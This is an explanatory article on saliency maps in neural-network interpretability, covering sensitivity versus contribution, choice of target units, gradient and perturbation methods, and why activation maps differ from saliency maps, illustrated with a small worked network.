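# Saliency maps for the units of a neural network: what they assign to each part of an input and how they are made

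## What a saliency map assigns to each part of an input

A saliency map is an array of scores that shows how much each part of one input influences one number inside a neural network. The parts are pixels or groups of pixels in a photograph, and words or fragments of words in a text. The number might be the network's score for the class "dog", or the activity of one component many layers before the output. Researchers usually display the map as a heatmap laid over the input.

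Such maps belong to interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its output. Bau (2024) writes in *Salience Maps* that this takes special tools because deep networks carry out long computations that are hard to follow, and because their inputs are things like pixels, which mean little one at a time. A saliency map relates the input directly to the output without describing the steps in between. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), for example, tests maps for networks that read mammograms, partly by checking whether the highest score falls within 5 millimetres of the lesion.

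*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, lists several other names for these maps, including "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map", "feature relevance" and "feature contribution". These names do not all fit the same quantity.

### One network, one input, one target

A saliency map is M = E(f, x, t), where f is the network, x is an input with N parts, t is the target (the one number to explain), and E is the method that computes the scores. M has N entries, one per part. A different network, input or target usually gives a different map.

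Published definitions make different parts of this formula explicit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, write the map as a function of the network and the input, while Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, write it as a function of the input and the class. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, seek the contribution of each input feature to the value of a target neuron. Their targets are output neurons, but the same definition applies to a neuron in the middle of a network because it also produces one number per input.

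The formula specifies the form of a saliency map but not what its scores measure. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that saliency has no single formal definition, and six years later Elisha and colleagues still found no consensus on what saliency maps are for.

The size of the parts matters too. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which is still recognisable when any one pixel is missing but much less so when a whole wheel is missing. The wheel is important even though none of its pixels is important alone. Many methods therefore score patches (small squares of pixels) or superpixels (irregular groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike).

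### Units, activations and gradients

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In image networks this function is very often ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The result for a given input is the neuron's activation.

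Many image networks have convolutional layers, in which the same small filter slides across the picture. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes a 224-by-224-pixel picture and runs 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels over it. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel, or feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter. Transformers, the other common design, cut an image into patches or a text into tokens and carry a list of numbers for each patch or token from layer to layer.

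From here on, a unit is anything inside a network that yields one number for a given input. Examples are a single neuron, the sum of a channel's activations over all positions, and a direction in a layer, which is a fixed weighted sum of that layer's activations. A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The target of a saliency map can be a logit or the activation of a hidden unit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the online journal Distill, observes that much interpretability work deals with the input and output layers, whose meaning is clear, although a network's power lies in the hidden layers between them.

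The gradient of a target is a list with one entry per input value. Each entry is the rate at which the target changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass.

A network with two inputs is enough to try this out by hand. The worked network, as it will be called, has three hidden neurons and one logit. On the input x1 = 3, x2 = 1 it computes:

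| Unit | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 |
| h2 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 3 |
| h3 | ReLU(x2 − 2) | 0 |
| logit y | 2h1 − h2 + 4h3 | 4 − 3 + 0 = 1 |

The neuron h3 is off, and x2 would have to exceed 2 to switch it on. The neuron h2 is active but has a weight of −1 in the logit, so anything that raises h2 lowers y through h2.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Sensitivity is how fast the target changes when an input part changes slightly. With h1 as the target, h1 equals x1 − x2 when x1 is larger than x2, so its gradient is (1, −1). If x1 is 3 and x2 is 1, raising x1 to 3.1 increases h1 from 2 to 2.1, and raising only x2 to 1.1 decreases h1 from 2 to 1.9. Both inputs change h1 at the same rate, so they look equally important by the size of the gradient.

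Contribution is a share of the target's value. It is measured from a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. With (0, 0) as the baseline, h1 starts at 0 and equals x1 − x2 along the straight line to the actual input. The share of x1 is therefore 3 × 1 = 3, and the share of x2 is 1 × (−1) = −1. The shares add up to 2, which is h1 at the input minus h1 at the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness. The contribution of x1 is three times as large in magnitude as that of x2, although the network, the input and the target are the same as before.

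Ancona and colleagues illustrate the gap with an investment example. Suppose that an investor's capital in ten years will be C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. The next dollar should go into x2, because its rate of 10 is higher than x1's rate of 1.05. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into x1 and only 1,000 into x2, then x1 contributes more to the final capital, 105,000 dollars compared with 10,000.

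*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience paper, gives a starker example, Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point where both inputs are 0. The derivative is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, whereas the two terms of the sum are 0 and 1. Treating these terms as the inputs' contributions assumes a baseline such as (0, π/2), where Y is 0. Measured from the baseline (0, 0), both contributions would be 0, since the input and the baseline coincide. A contribution is always relative to some baseline, and choosing one is a problem in itself.

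Current writing uses "saliency map" for both sensitivity and contribution. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines it as the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, which is sensitivity, while *CE-FAM* (2025), a paper on explaining networks through concepts, describes saliency maps as visualising each pixel's contribution. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, as does *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). These terms are confusing because surveys such as *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) use "local" for an explanation of a single sample and "global" for an explanation of the entire model. In the surveys' sense, every saliency map discussed so far is local.

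Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, for piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks, no saliency map can in general both reflect sensitivity and be complete. A map that reflects sensitivity should stay the same throughout any region in which the network is linear. A map is complete, in their broad sense, if the network's output can be recovered from the map and the input. The gradient meets both requirements for h1. Multiplying (1, −1) by the inputs and adding the products gives the output, 2. For h2, the gradient is (1, 1) and the products, 3 and 1, add up to 4, but the output is 3 because h2 also has a bias of −1. A linear function of N inputs has N weights and a bias, but a saliency map has only N numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to score the biases as well, so the result is no longer just a map of scores for the parts of the input.

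### What a negative score means

Both maps of h1 give x2 a score of −1, but with different meanings. In the gradient map, the score means that raising x2 a little would lower h1. In the contribution map, it means that setting x2 to its baseline of 0 would raise h1 from 2 to 3, so the present value of x2 lowers h1 by 1.

The gradient and the contribution can have different signs. On the input (3, −1), the gradient of h1 is still (1, −1), but h1 is now 4 and the contributions are 3 and 1, because the second value and its gradient are both negative. Negative inputs are common because preprocessing for many image networks subtracts the average from the pixel values.

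A large negative score means that a part of the input works against the target, whereas a score near zero means that the part hardly matters. Ancona and colleagues found such suppression in a network that classifies handwritten digits, where the target went up when they blanked out pixels with negative scores. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods they tried were poor at predicting the sign of a pixel's effect, so a negative score on a single pixel there is weak evidence of suppression.

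Many maps contain no negative scores. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, define relevance scores as numbers between 0 and 1, and *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* evaluates only the positive part of each map. Other methods keep only the magnitude of each score, so the map no longer shows whether an input raises h1, as x1 does, or lowers it, as x2 does.

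### What a method needs access to

Methods for computing the scores differ in how much of the network they need to reach.

| Access | What it allows | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Change the input and record how the target moves | Occlusion: cover part of the image with a grey square | Black-box |
| Activations readable | Use the values inside the network as well | Score-CAM: use a layer's activations as masks on the image | White-box |
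| Gradients available | Trace the target back to all input parts at once | Gradient maps, integrated gradients | White-box |

*Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between white-box methods, which assume access to gradients or to the activations of particular layers, and black-box methods, which alter the input and measure the effect on the output. According to *Concepts of Saliency and Explainability in AI*, part of the documentation for the black-box saliency package xaitk-saliency, a white-box method typically needs only one forward and backward pass but depends on the network's architecture. A black-box method must run the model repeatedly, but it works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs, even a decision tree. Experiments with RISE, a black-box method that hides random regions, used up to 8,000 masked copies of a single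 image.

A black-box map of the hidden unit h1 requires access to the value of h1, which an outside user who receives only the logit y does not have. The method still counts as black-box if it uses nothing else from inside the network, because it treats everything between the input and h1 as a closed box with one output.

The term "black box" causes confusion because it also has a looser meaning, unrelated to access. Wan and colleagues apply it to most trained models, whose structure they consider too complex for people to understand. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) likewise calls a deep network "the black box" when discussing how to attribute its predictions to its inputs. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods in computer vision, lists gradient analysis, a white-box method, among the ways to explain a "black box" model, by which it means an opaque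 network.

Some methods that alter the input also need access to the network's internals, so they are not black-box. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes a search for the smallest region of an image whose blurring changes the class score the most. The search adjusts its mask using gradients passed back through the network, although the abstract calls the method model-agnostic. Ayyar and colleagues later classified it as black-box, while Plummer and colleagues classified it as white-box. By the test of access, Plummer and colleagues are right, because someone who can only submit images and read scores could not run the search. The same idea would be black-box if the search used trial and error instead of gradients.

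### Where the term comes from

The phrase "saliency map" comes from the study of human and animal vision. In 1985 Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed a model of attention built around one. Itti and Koch (2001) describe a saliency map as a two-dimensional map that encodes how conspicuous each location in a visual scene is. The version in Niebur and Koch's *Control of Selective Visual Attention* draws on intensity, colour, orientation and change over time. Researchers use such maps to predict where people will look. These maps depend only on the picture and have no target. A red car on a grey street would score high in one of them, but it may score close to zero in a saliency map for the logit "tree".

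By the mid-1990s, researchers were using the term "saliency map" for neural networks. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained networks on brain scans and wanted to find out which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) were important to the networks' predictions. They took the word "saliency" from Optimal Brain Damage, a method for estimating how much each weight in a network matters. They defined a voxel's saliency as the change in training error when that voxel is removed from every scan. For a network that predicted the frequency of eye movements from 64 scans, the largest cluster of high scores was in the visual cortex, which other methods of analysis had also identified. Because the training error is a total over all the scans, this procedure gives one map per network, not one per input.

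The term "saliency map" has had its present sense since 2013. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply. They also recorded the total activation of one channel in the fifth layer, producing an early saliency map for a hidden unit, though they called the technique occlusion sensitivity. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the "image-specific class saliency map" in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and computed it from the gradient of a class score. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classification in 2010.

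Simonyan and colleagues also made synthetic images, which are easy to mistake for saliency maps. They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise a class score minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared pixel values. The result shows what the network associates with the class and doesn't depend on any particular photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) distinguishes saliency methods, which are meant to explain a network's response to an individual sample, from synthesised images, which are meant to explain a unit's general sensitivity. For h1 with λ = 0.1, the best synthetic input is (5, −5), whether the input of interest is (3, 1) or anything else.

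## Choosing the unit or logit to explain

A saliency map for a class can explain its logit or its probability, which softmax computes from the logits z as p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). With only two classes, p1 depends on nothing but the difference between the logits. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input, the chain rule gives

∇p1 = p1(1 − p1) · ∇(z1 − z2).

If the logits are 10 and 0, p1 is 0.99995 and the factor p1(1 − p1) is about 0.000045. A small change to the image then barely changes the probability, even where it changes the logits considerably. Every entry in the map shrinks by the same factor, so after rescaling for display the probability's map looks the same as the map of the logit difference. Comparing scores between images can be misleading, however. If a second image has logits of 1 and 0, its factor is 0.197, more than 4,000 times as large, so the probability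 would seem far more sensitive to changes in that image even if the logits had identical gradients in both.

With more classes, the gradient of p_c is p_c times the sum of p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k) over all classes k. Each difference is weighted by the probability p_k, so the map mostly contrasts class c with the most probable other class.

Simonyan and colleagues used logits. They explained this choice for synthetic class images, where an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes, so the resulting image need not look like the class of interest. They also tried probabilities and found the images less visually distinct. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) also targeted the score before softmax when ranking the filters of an image classifier in *How Important Is a Neuron?*.

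### Comparing two classes

Explaining a logit also has a drawback, because a change to the input can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability. Let the worked network have a second class with logit v = 2h1 − 4. On the input (3, 1), y is 1 and v is 0, so the first class has a probability of 0.73. The gradient of y is (1, −3) and the gradient of v is (2, −2), so the gradient of y − v is (−1, −1), where the sign for x1 is the opposite of its sign in the gradient of y. Raising x1 from 3 to 3.1 raises y from 1 to 1.1, but it raises v from 0 to 0.2, and the probability of the first class drops to 0.71.

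Both maps are correct. In the map of y, x1 has a positive score because it raises y. In the map of y − v, its score is negative because it raises v, the other class's logit, by more than it raises y. The difference y − v is the natural target for explaining why the network outputs one class rather than the other.

Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's saliency map. For this reason, *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026), which presents a method for finding informative units in networks that take DNA sequences as input, subtracts each unit's average relevance over all classes from its relevance to each class, so that only the differences between classes remain.

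In some applications, the difference between two outputs is itself meaningful. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a prostate cancer model that outputs the probability of death with treatment and without it. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the treatment, and a map of that difference scores the patient's features by their influence on the effect.

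A difference of logits is usually the better target for explaining the network's decision, since it leaves out everything that cannot affect that decision. It requires choosing another class to compare against, and the map for "dog rather than wolf" may look nothing like the map for "dog rather than bicycle". A single logit makes more sense when the classes aren't really alternatives, as in a photograph that contains both a dog and a cat. Someone who has only the probabilities can still compute the difference, because log p1 − log p2 equals z1 − z2, but cannot recover either logit alone.

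Any other number computed from the outputs can also be the target. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) calls the target a "quantity of interest" and lets the user choose it. The code for *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) offers the top logit, the sum of the few highest logits, and the entropy of the output, which measures the network's uncertainty. When the target is the entropy, the map scores each pixel by how much it raises or lowers that uncertainty, regardless of which class it favors.

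### Neurons, channels and directions

Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that gradients can visualise activity in any layer. But there are more ways to get the single number to explain from a hidden layer than from the output layer.

The simplest target is a neuron at one position. In a convolutional network, it can depend only on its receptive field, the part of the image that its chain of filters covers, so its map is zero everywhere else. In the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, the receptive field is 7 by 7 pixels.

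A neuron that is off, such as h3 in the worked network, has a blank gradient map because small changes to the input leave it at zero. Its sum before ReLU, x2 − 2, still has the gradient (0, 1), so using this sum as the target shows what would push the neuron towards switching on.

Explaining a whole channel requires combining its values at different positions into one number, and the way they are combined affects the map. For example, sliding the formula of h1, ReLU(left − right), along a row of four pixels with the values 3, 1, 4 and 0 gives the activations 2, 0 and 4.

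| Target | Value | Gradient for the four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over positions | 6 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Mean over positions | 2 | (1/3, −1/3, 1/3, −1/3) |
| Maximum over positions | 4 | (0, 0, 1, −1) |

The sum and the mean of a channel's values over all positions give the same map up to a constant factor. The maximum gives a map of the strongest position only, and a tiny change in the image can make another position the strongest and move the whole map. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same choice for a related task, finding the images in a dataset that best represent a channel. Ranking images by the sum tends to pick those in which the channel's pattern occurs in several places. Ranking by the maximum picks images with one strong occurrence, which may be so small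 that a viewer struggles to see what the channel responds to. If the values are taken before ReLU, the sum also includes negative values, which can cancel positive ones.

A direction is a weighted sum of activations, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. The direction h1 + h2 has the gradient (1, −1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0), so it does not depend on x2, although both of its neurons do. The logit y is also a direction, with weights 2, −1 and 4.

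A layer has infinitely many directions, and most of them probably mean little to a person. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested this on the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, after training on photographs of places. It counted how many labelled concepts, such as objects, textures and colours, matched at least one unit. Replacing the layer's 256 channels with 256 random directions that carried exactly the same information reduced the count by 80%. The random directions could still track concepts missing from the fixed list used in the test, but the result is a reason to prefer the network's own channels to arbitrary mixtures of them.

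A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to search for better directions. It rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero, and can reconstruct h from them. In a common design, each latent is z = ReLU(w · (h − b)), where the autoencoder learns the weights w and the offset b. Such a latent is therefore a direction with a threshold, and backpropagation can run from it through the autoencoder and the original network to the pixels.

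In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) made maps of this kind for a ResNet-18 classifier by adapting a technique that normally targets a class. The network classified a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball as "church", and the class map mainly covered the tower. Among the maps for the most active latents, one covered the church building, another the tower, and another the golf ball. Weakening the network's use of the "church" latent changed the prediction to "golf ball". The network had therefore represented the golf ball, although the class map mostly missed it.

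A saliency map of a hidden unit indicates which parts of the input affect it, which may not be enough to identify what the unit detects. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined autoencoders whose training encourages each latent unit to track one property of the image, such as the position or size of a shape. They trained 120 of them on each of two datasets and, for each dataset, picked the one whose units had the least similar maps. Even in these, a unit could respond to one digit but not to a similar one, or its map could highlight the inside of one square but only the edges of another. Stronger pressure to separate the properties did not reliably make the maps less alike, and on the dataset of simple shapes they became more alike. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that because position and size can both be read from a shape's edges, units that track different properties may depend on the same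 pixels.

### Whole representations

Some networks have no classes. An encoder, for example, turns an image into a representation, a vector of perhaps hundreds of numbers, which another program uses to search or group images. Someone who wants to know what in the image determined the whole vector, rather than one entry, must first reduce the vector to a single number, usually by measuring its similarity to a reference vector.

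Crabbé and van der Schaar use the representation of the unmodified image, f(x), as a fixed reference. Their target is its inner product with the representation of the varying input x̃, g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃). Entries that are zero in f(x) drop out, and large ones count most. In the worked network, the hidden layer's representation of (3, 1) is (2, 3, 0), so the target is 2h1 + 3h2. Its gradient is 2 × (1, −1) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 1), whereas the gradient of the logit y was (1, −3). Increasing x2 therefore raises the target slightly but strongly lowers the logit, so a map of the representation can't replace a map of the output the network computes from it.

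If a method is complete for ordinary targets, it is also complete for the inner product, so its scores add up to the squared length of the representation minus a constant. Here the squared length is 4 + 9 = 13. If the baseline is (0, 0), where all three hidden neurons are off, the constant is 0 and the scores add up to 13.

To check the maps, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the highest-scoring inputs with baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. For encoders of digits, heart signals and small photographs, it moved much further than when they replaced random inputs. They also compared digit encoders trained for different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in missing parts. The correlations between these encoders' maps were only 0.31 to 0.44, so the encoders relied on partly different pixels in the same pictures.

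RELAX, the method of Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations. It hides random regions of the image, computes the cosine between the representations of the masked and the original image, and repeats this N times. The score of pixel (i, j) is

R_ij = (1/N) · Σ_n s(h, h_n) · M_ij(n),

where h and h_n are the two representations, s is their cosine similarity, and M_ij(n) is 1 if mask n leaves the pixel visible, 0 if it hides it, and something in between near the edges of a hidden region. A pixel scores high if the representation stays close to the original whenever the pixel is visible.

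The cosine ignores the length of the vectors, so if all activations doubled from (2, 3, 0) to (4, 6, 0), the inner product would go from 13 to 26 and the cosine would stay at 1. Wickstrøm and colleagues see this as an advantage, because many encoders have a cosine in their training objective. However, a plain gradient map of the cosine would be blank. The cosine between a representation and itself is 1, the highest possible value, so its gradient at the original image is zero. Masking avoids this problem because it changes the image substantially.

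RELAX also estimates an uncertainty for each pixel from the spread of the similarities. In a photograph with one bird in front and another in the background, three encoders all relied on the bird in front, with low uncertainty, but disagreed about the one in the background. Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks and reported that the error of each score was below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. Their formula, N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²) for an error t and a failure probability δ, requires about 26,500 masks for that guarantee. With 3,000 masks, it guarantees only an error below about 0.03 at the same probability.

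The reference can also be a different image. Plummer and colleagues explain why a network scores two pictures as similar, and stress that the map of one picture depends on the other. A ring may match one necklace by its colour and another by its shape. Usually one masks only the picture to be explained. Masking both allows for interactions between them, but it multiplies the number of runs and can produce contradictory evidence. For example, if two garments match because both have a special button, hiding one button lowers the similarity, but hiding both may raise it again.

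### What drives a unit and what acts through it

The maps described so far explain a hidden unit's own activation. But researchers often study a unit for its role in the output, and then they need to separate what in the input drives the unit from what in the input acts on the logit through the unit. Melander and colleagues use two terms from neuroscience, calling a unit's sensitivity to the input its receptive field and its effect on the output its projective field. They call the combination of the two the unit's contribution.

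For gradients, the combination is a product. Their method, CODEC, computes the sensitivity of the output y to pixel i through channel c at position p as

A_i = (∂y/∂h_c,p) · (∂h_c,p/∂x_i),

and adds up these products over all positions and over the selected channels. In the worked network, the gradient of y splits as follows:

| Unit | Effect on y | Gradient of the unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
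| h1 | 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| h2 | −1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| h3 | 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Whole layer | | | (1, −3) |

Raising x1 increases y by 2 per unit through h1 and decreases it by 1 through h2. The ordinary gradient map shows only the net score of 1, which hides these opposing effects on the logit. The contributions through hidden units add up to the full gradient only when they cover every unit in a single layer. Units in different layers lie on the same paths, so adding their products would count those paths twice.

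For a single neuron, the map of the input's effect on the output through that neuron is the neuron's own map times a constant, which can be negative, as it is for h2. This may not hold for a channel, because the output may use the channel differently at each position. In the row of pixels with the values 3, 1, 4 and 0, suppose that a logit rises with the channel's first activation and falls equally fast with its last. The map of the channel's sum is still (1, −1, 1, −1), but the map of the input's effect on the logit through the channel is (1, −1, −1, 1).

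CODEC then multiplies each sensitivity by the pixel's value to get a contribution, which gives (6, −2) through h1 and (−3, −1) through h2. Melander and colleagues state that the pixel scores add up to the contribution of the selected channels. This is true of h1, which adds 2 × 2 = 4 to y. The scores for h2 add up to −4, but h2 adds −3 to y, because the scores again leave out the bias.

To decide which channels to select, Melander and colleagues computed the contribution of every channel in selected layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 50,000 photographs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to find groups of channels that act together. One group that correlated with the class "violin" picked out shiny wood, even in pictures of other things. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely tied to "black widow", largely eliminated the network's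 ability to recognise that spider but hardly changed its accuracy on other classes. Groups based on contributions worked better in such tests than groups based on activations.

These removals are good evidence that the method finds the right channels, but they do not test the pixel maps, for which Melander and colleagues give only examples. The grouping also used only positive contributions, so a channel that lowers the target, like h2 in the worked network, would not appear in any group.

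Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, addresses the same question by computing contributions from the start. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the value of a logit backwards, dividing the amount at each neuron among that neuron's inputs in proportion to what they supplied. At a chosen layer, concept relevance propagation keeps only the amounts at the selected channel, sets the others to zero, and continues down to the pixels. In the worked network, y = 1 consists of 4 from h1 and −3 from h2. Keeping only the 4 at h1 and dividing it between x1 and x2 in the proportion 3 to −1 gives 6 and −2, the same scores as the product above. The result is a conditional map, which shows what reached the logit through the selected channel.

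Achtibat and colleagues used conditional maps to compare four channels of VGG-16, another image classifier, that all respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, all four were active in similar places. For the logit "remote control", however, two channels for round buttons had positive scores, a channel for keyboard layouts had negative scores, and the fourth had scores near zero. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel mattered for a different class, "typewriter keyboard". Someone who saw only where the channels were active might have merged them into one "button" detector and missed that the network uses them to tell the classes apart.

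In another case, they traced part of the evidence for the class "safe" to a faint watermark on the photographs. Conditional maps of a single channel located similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers. The same channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so removing the channel could have harmed predictions that used it legitimately.

They also asked 25 participants per method to judge whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With the conditional maps, participants recognised an influence in 89% of the cases where there was one and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the others. The best of the four competing methods reached 75% and 53%. But only the conditional maps came with example images illustrating each channel, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the maps alone. Participants also rated the conditional maps with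 their examples the least clear of the five explanations.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), applies the same split to programs that learn to play video games. They compute an input map for each important neuron in the last hidden layer, multiply each map by that neuron's relevance to the output, and add up the results over all pixels of an object such as the ball or the paddle.

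### How much a unit matters

A related problem is to give each hidden unit one score for its importance to the output. It matters here because such scores often decide which units get a map. Internal influence, the measure in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, is the average gradient of the target with respect to the unit over a chosen set of inputs. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, also takes into account how much the unit itself changes. For input part i, baseline x′ and unit h, it is

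(x_i − x′_i) · ∫ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i) dα,

where F is the target and α runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line from the baseline to the input. This is integrated gradients, a method of dividing the target's value among the inputs, with the chain rule applied at one layer. Adding up over i gives the total conductance of the unit.

In the worked network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the internal influences of h1, h2 and h3 along this line are 2, −1 and 4. Their conductances are 4, −3 and 0. The conductances of any complete layer add up to the value of y minus its value at the baseline, which is 1 here. h3 has the highest internal influence even though it is off along the whole line.

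Dhamdhere and colleagues regard such cases as errors. Their example is a unit that computes −x and whose value is the network's output. At x = 1 the output is −1, the unit's conductance is −1, and its internal influence is +1, which they call the wrong sign. But raising the unit's value does raise the output, so +1 is correct as a sensitivity. This is the same disagreement between sensitivity and contribution, now applied to a hidden layer, and *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* itself distinguishes "influence" from "attribution" in a similar way.

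Conductance identified the filters a prediction depends on better than internal influence did. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off important filters one at a time on 100 photographs and recorded the drop in the logit. The drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence and 0.07 with plain activation. Its correlation with the product of gradient and activation was 0.92, though they warn that switching off filters one at a time favours this measure. Switching off high-conductance filters changed the predicted class after 3.7 filters on average, while switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

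The sample was small because their computation of conductance was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that total conductance equals integrated gradients computed directly on the hidden layer, which is faster because it needs only standard gradient operations.

### Why an activation map is not a saliency map

The near-zero correlation for activation is a reason for caution about activation maps, which are very common. An activation map shows where in a layer a unit is active, and it looks just like a saliency map once enlarged to the size of the image. Making one takes a single forward pass. But its values belong to positions in the layer, and it doesn't show which pixels produced them or what the network does with them afterwards. As Melander and colleagues note, a strongly active unit may be lowering the output.

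*Network Dissection* uses activation maps to label units. For each channel, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed over the whole dataset. They enlarged each activation map, kept the regions above the threshold, and compared them with outlines that people had drawn around lamps, wheels, patches of sky and so on. They counted a channel as a detector of a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area covered by the regions and the outlines. Human raters accepted 71% of the resulting labels for AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

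That procedure shows that a channel is active in the same place as a concept. In a convolutional network, this is also fair evidence of what causes the activation, because each position has a limited receptive field centred on it. But the field can be much larger than the highlighted region, so a unit that seems to detect wheels may partly depend on the road beneath them.

In a transformer, a unit's position is a weaker guide to which part of the image affects it, because attention layers let every patch take in information from every other patch. In an image of two patches, for example, attention might copy the brightness of patch 1 into the numbers stored for patch 2, where a unit responds to it. The unit's activation map would then highlight patch 2, even though changing that patch has no effect on the unit, while its saliency map would highlight patch 1.

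*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) looked for this effect in a real network, CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer that matches images with captions. Han and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each layer with 500 million image patches. People usually interpret an SAE latent by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues instead treated the latent's activation at a patch as the target of a saliency map and scored all the patches of the image. They call the method CaFE (causal feature explanation) and the resulting map the latent's effective receptive field.

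One latent, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. The saliency map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the latent reportedly responded only when such pills appeared together with a frowning face. A "roaring face" latent responded only when eyes and a nose were present as well as an open mouth. Labels based on the most active patches would have missed these dependencies.

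To test the maps, they inserted the original patches into a blank image in order of their scores and measured how much of the latent's activation came back. Across the layers they tested, ordering the patches by saliency restored more of it than ordering them by activation. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, worked best of the four ways of computing the map. The saliency maps had a modest advantage even for latents that were active in the right place.

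Han and colleagues then went through the first 100 latents of each layer by hand and marked those whose most active patches did not agree with the saliency map. They found few before layer 9, and those were active only at the class token, an extra position that stands for the whole image. The share of marked latents peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many of these latents stood for abstract or composite ideas such as "three" or "knight in armour".

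By the same count, around 86 of the 100 latents at layer 22 were active roughly where their evidence was, and the share was higher in other layers. Activation maps were therefore misleading for a minority of latents in this network, but identifying those latents required computing the saliency maps. The 14% figure is also rough, since even if the first 100 latents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. The labelling was subjective, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and they compared activations with their own saliency maps, so any error in those maps would also distort the count. The insertion tests are more independent evidence, but they measure how the latents respond to half-empty images, which the network would seldom be given in practice.

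The method also needs a forward and a backward pass for every latent and image, which takes a lot of compute for an autoencoder with thousands of latents. Han and colleagues studied only one image encoder. Attention mixes tokens in much the same way in language models, which they left for later work.

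## White-box maps from gradients and inner layers

The gradient map is the oldest white-box map still in wide use. Simonyan and colleagues justify it with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. Although a deep network is nonlinear, its logit is approximately linear near any one image, with the entries of the gradient as the weights.

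### One backward pass to the pixels

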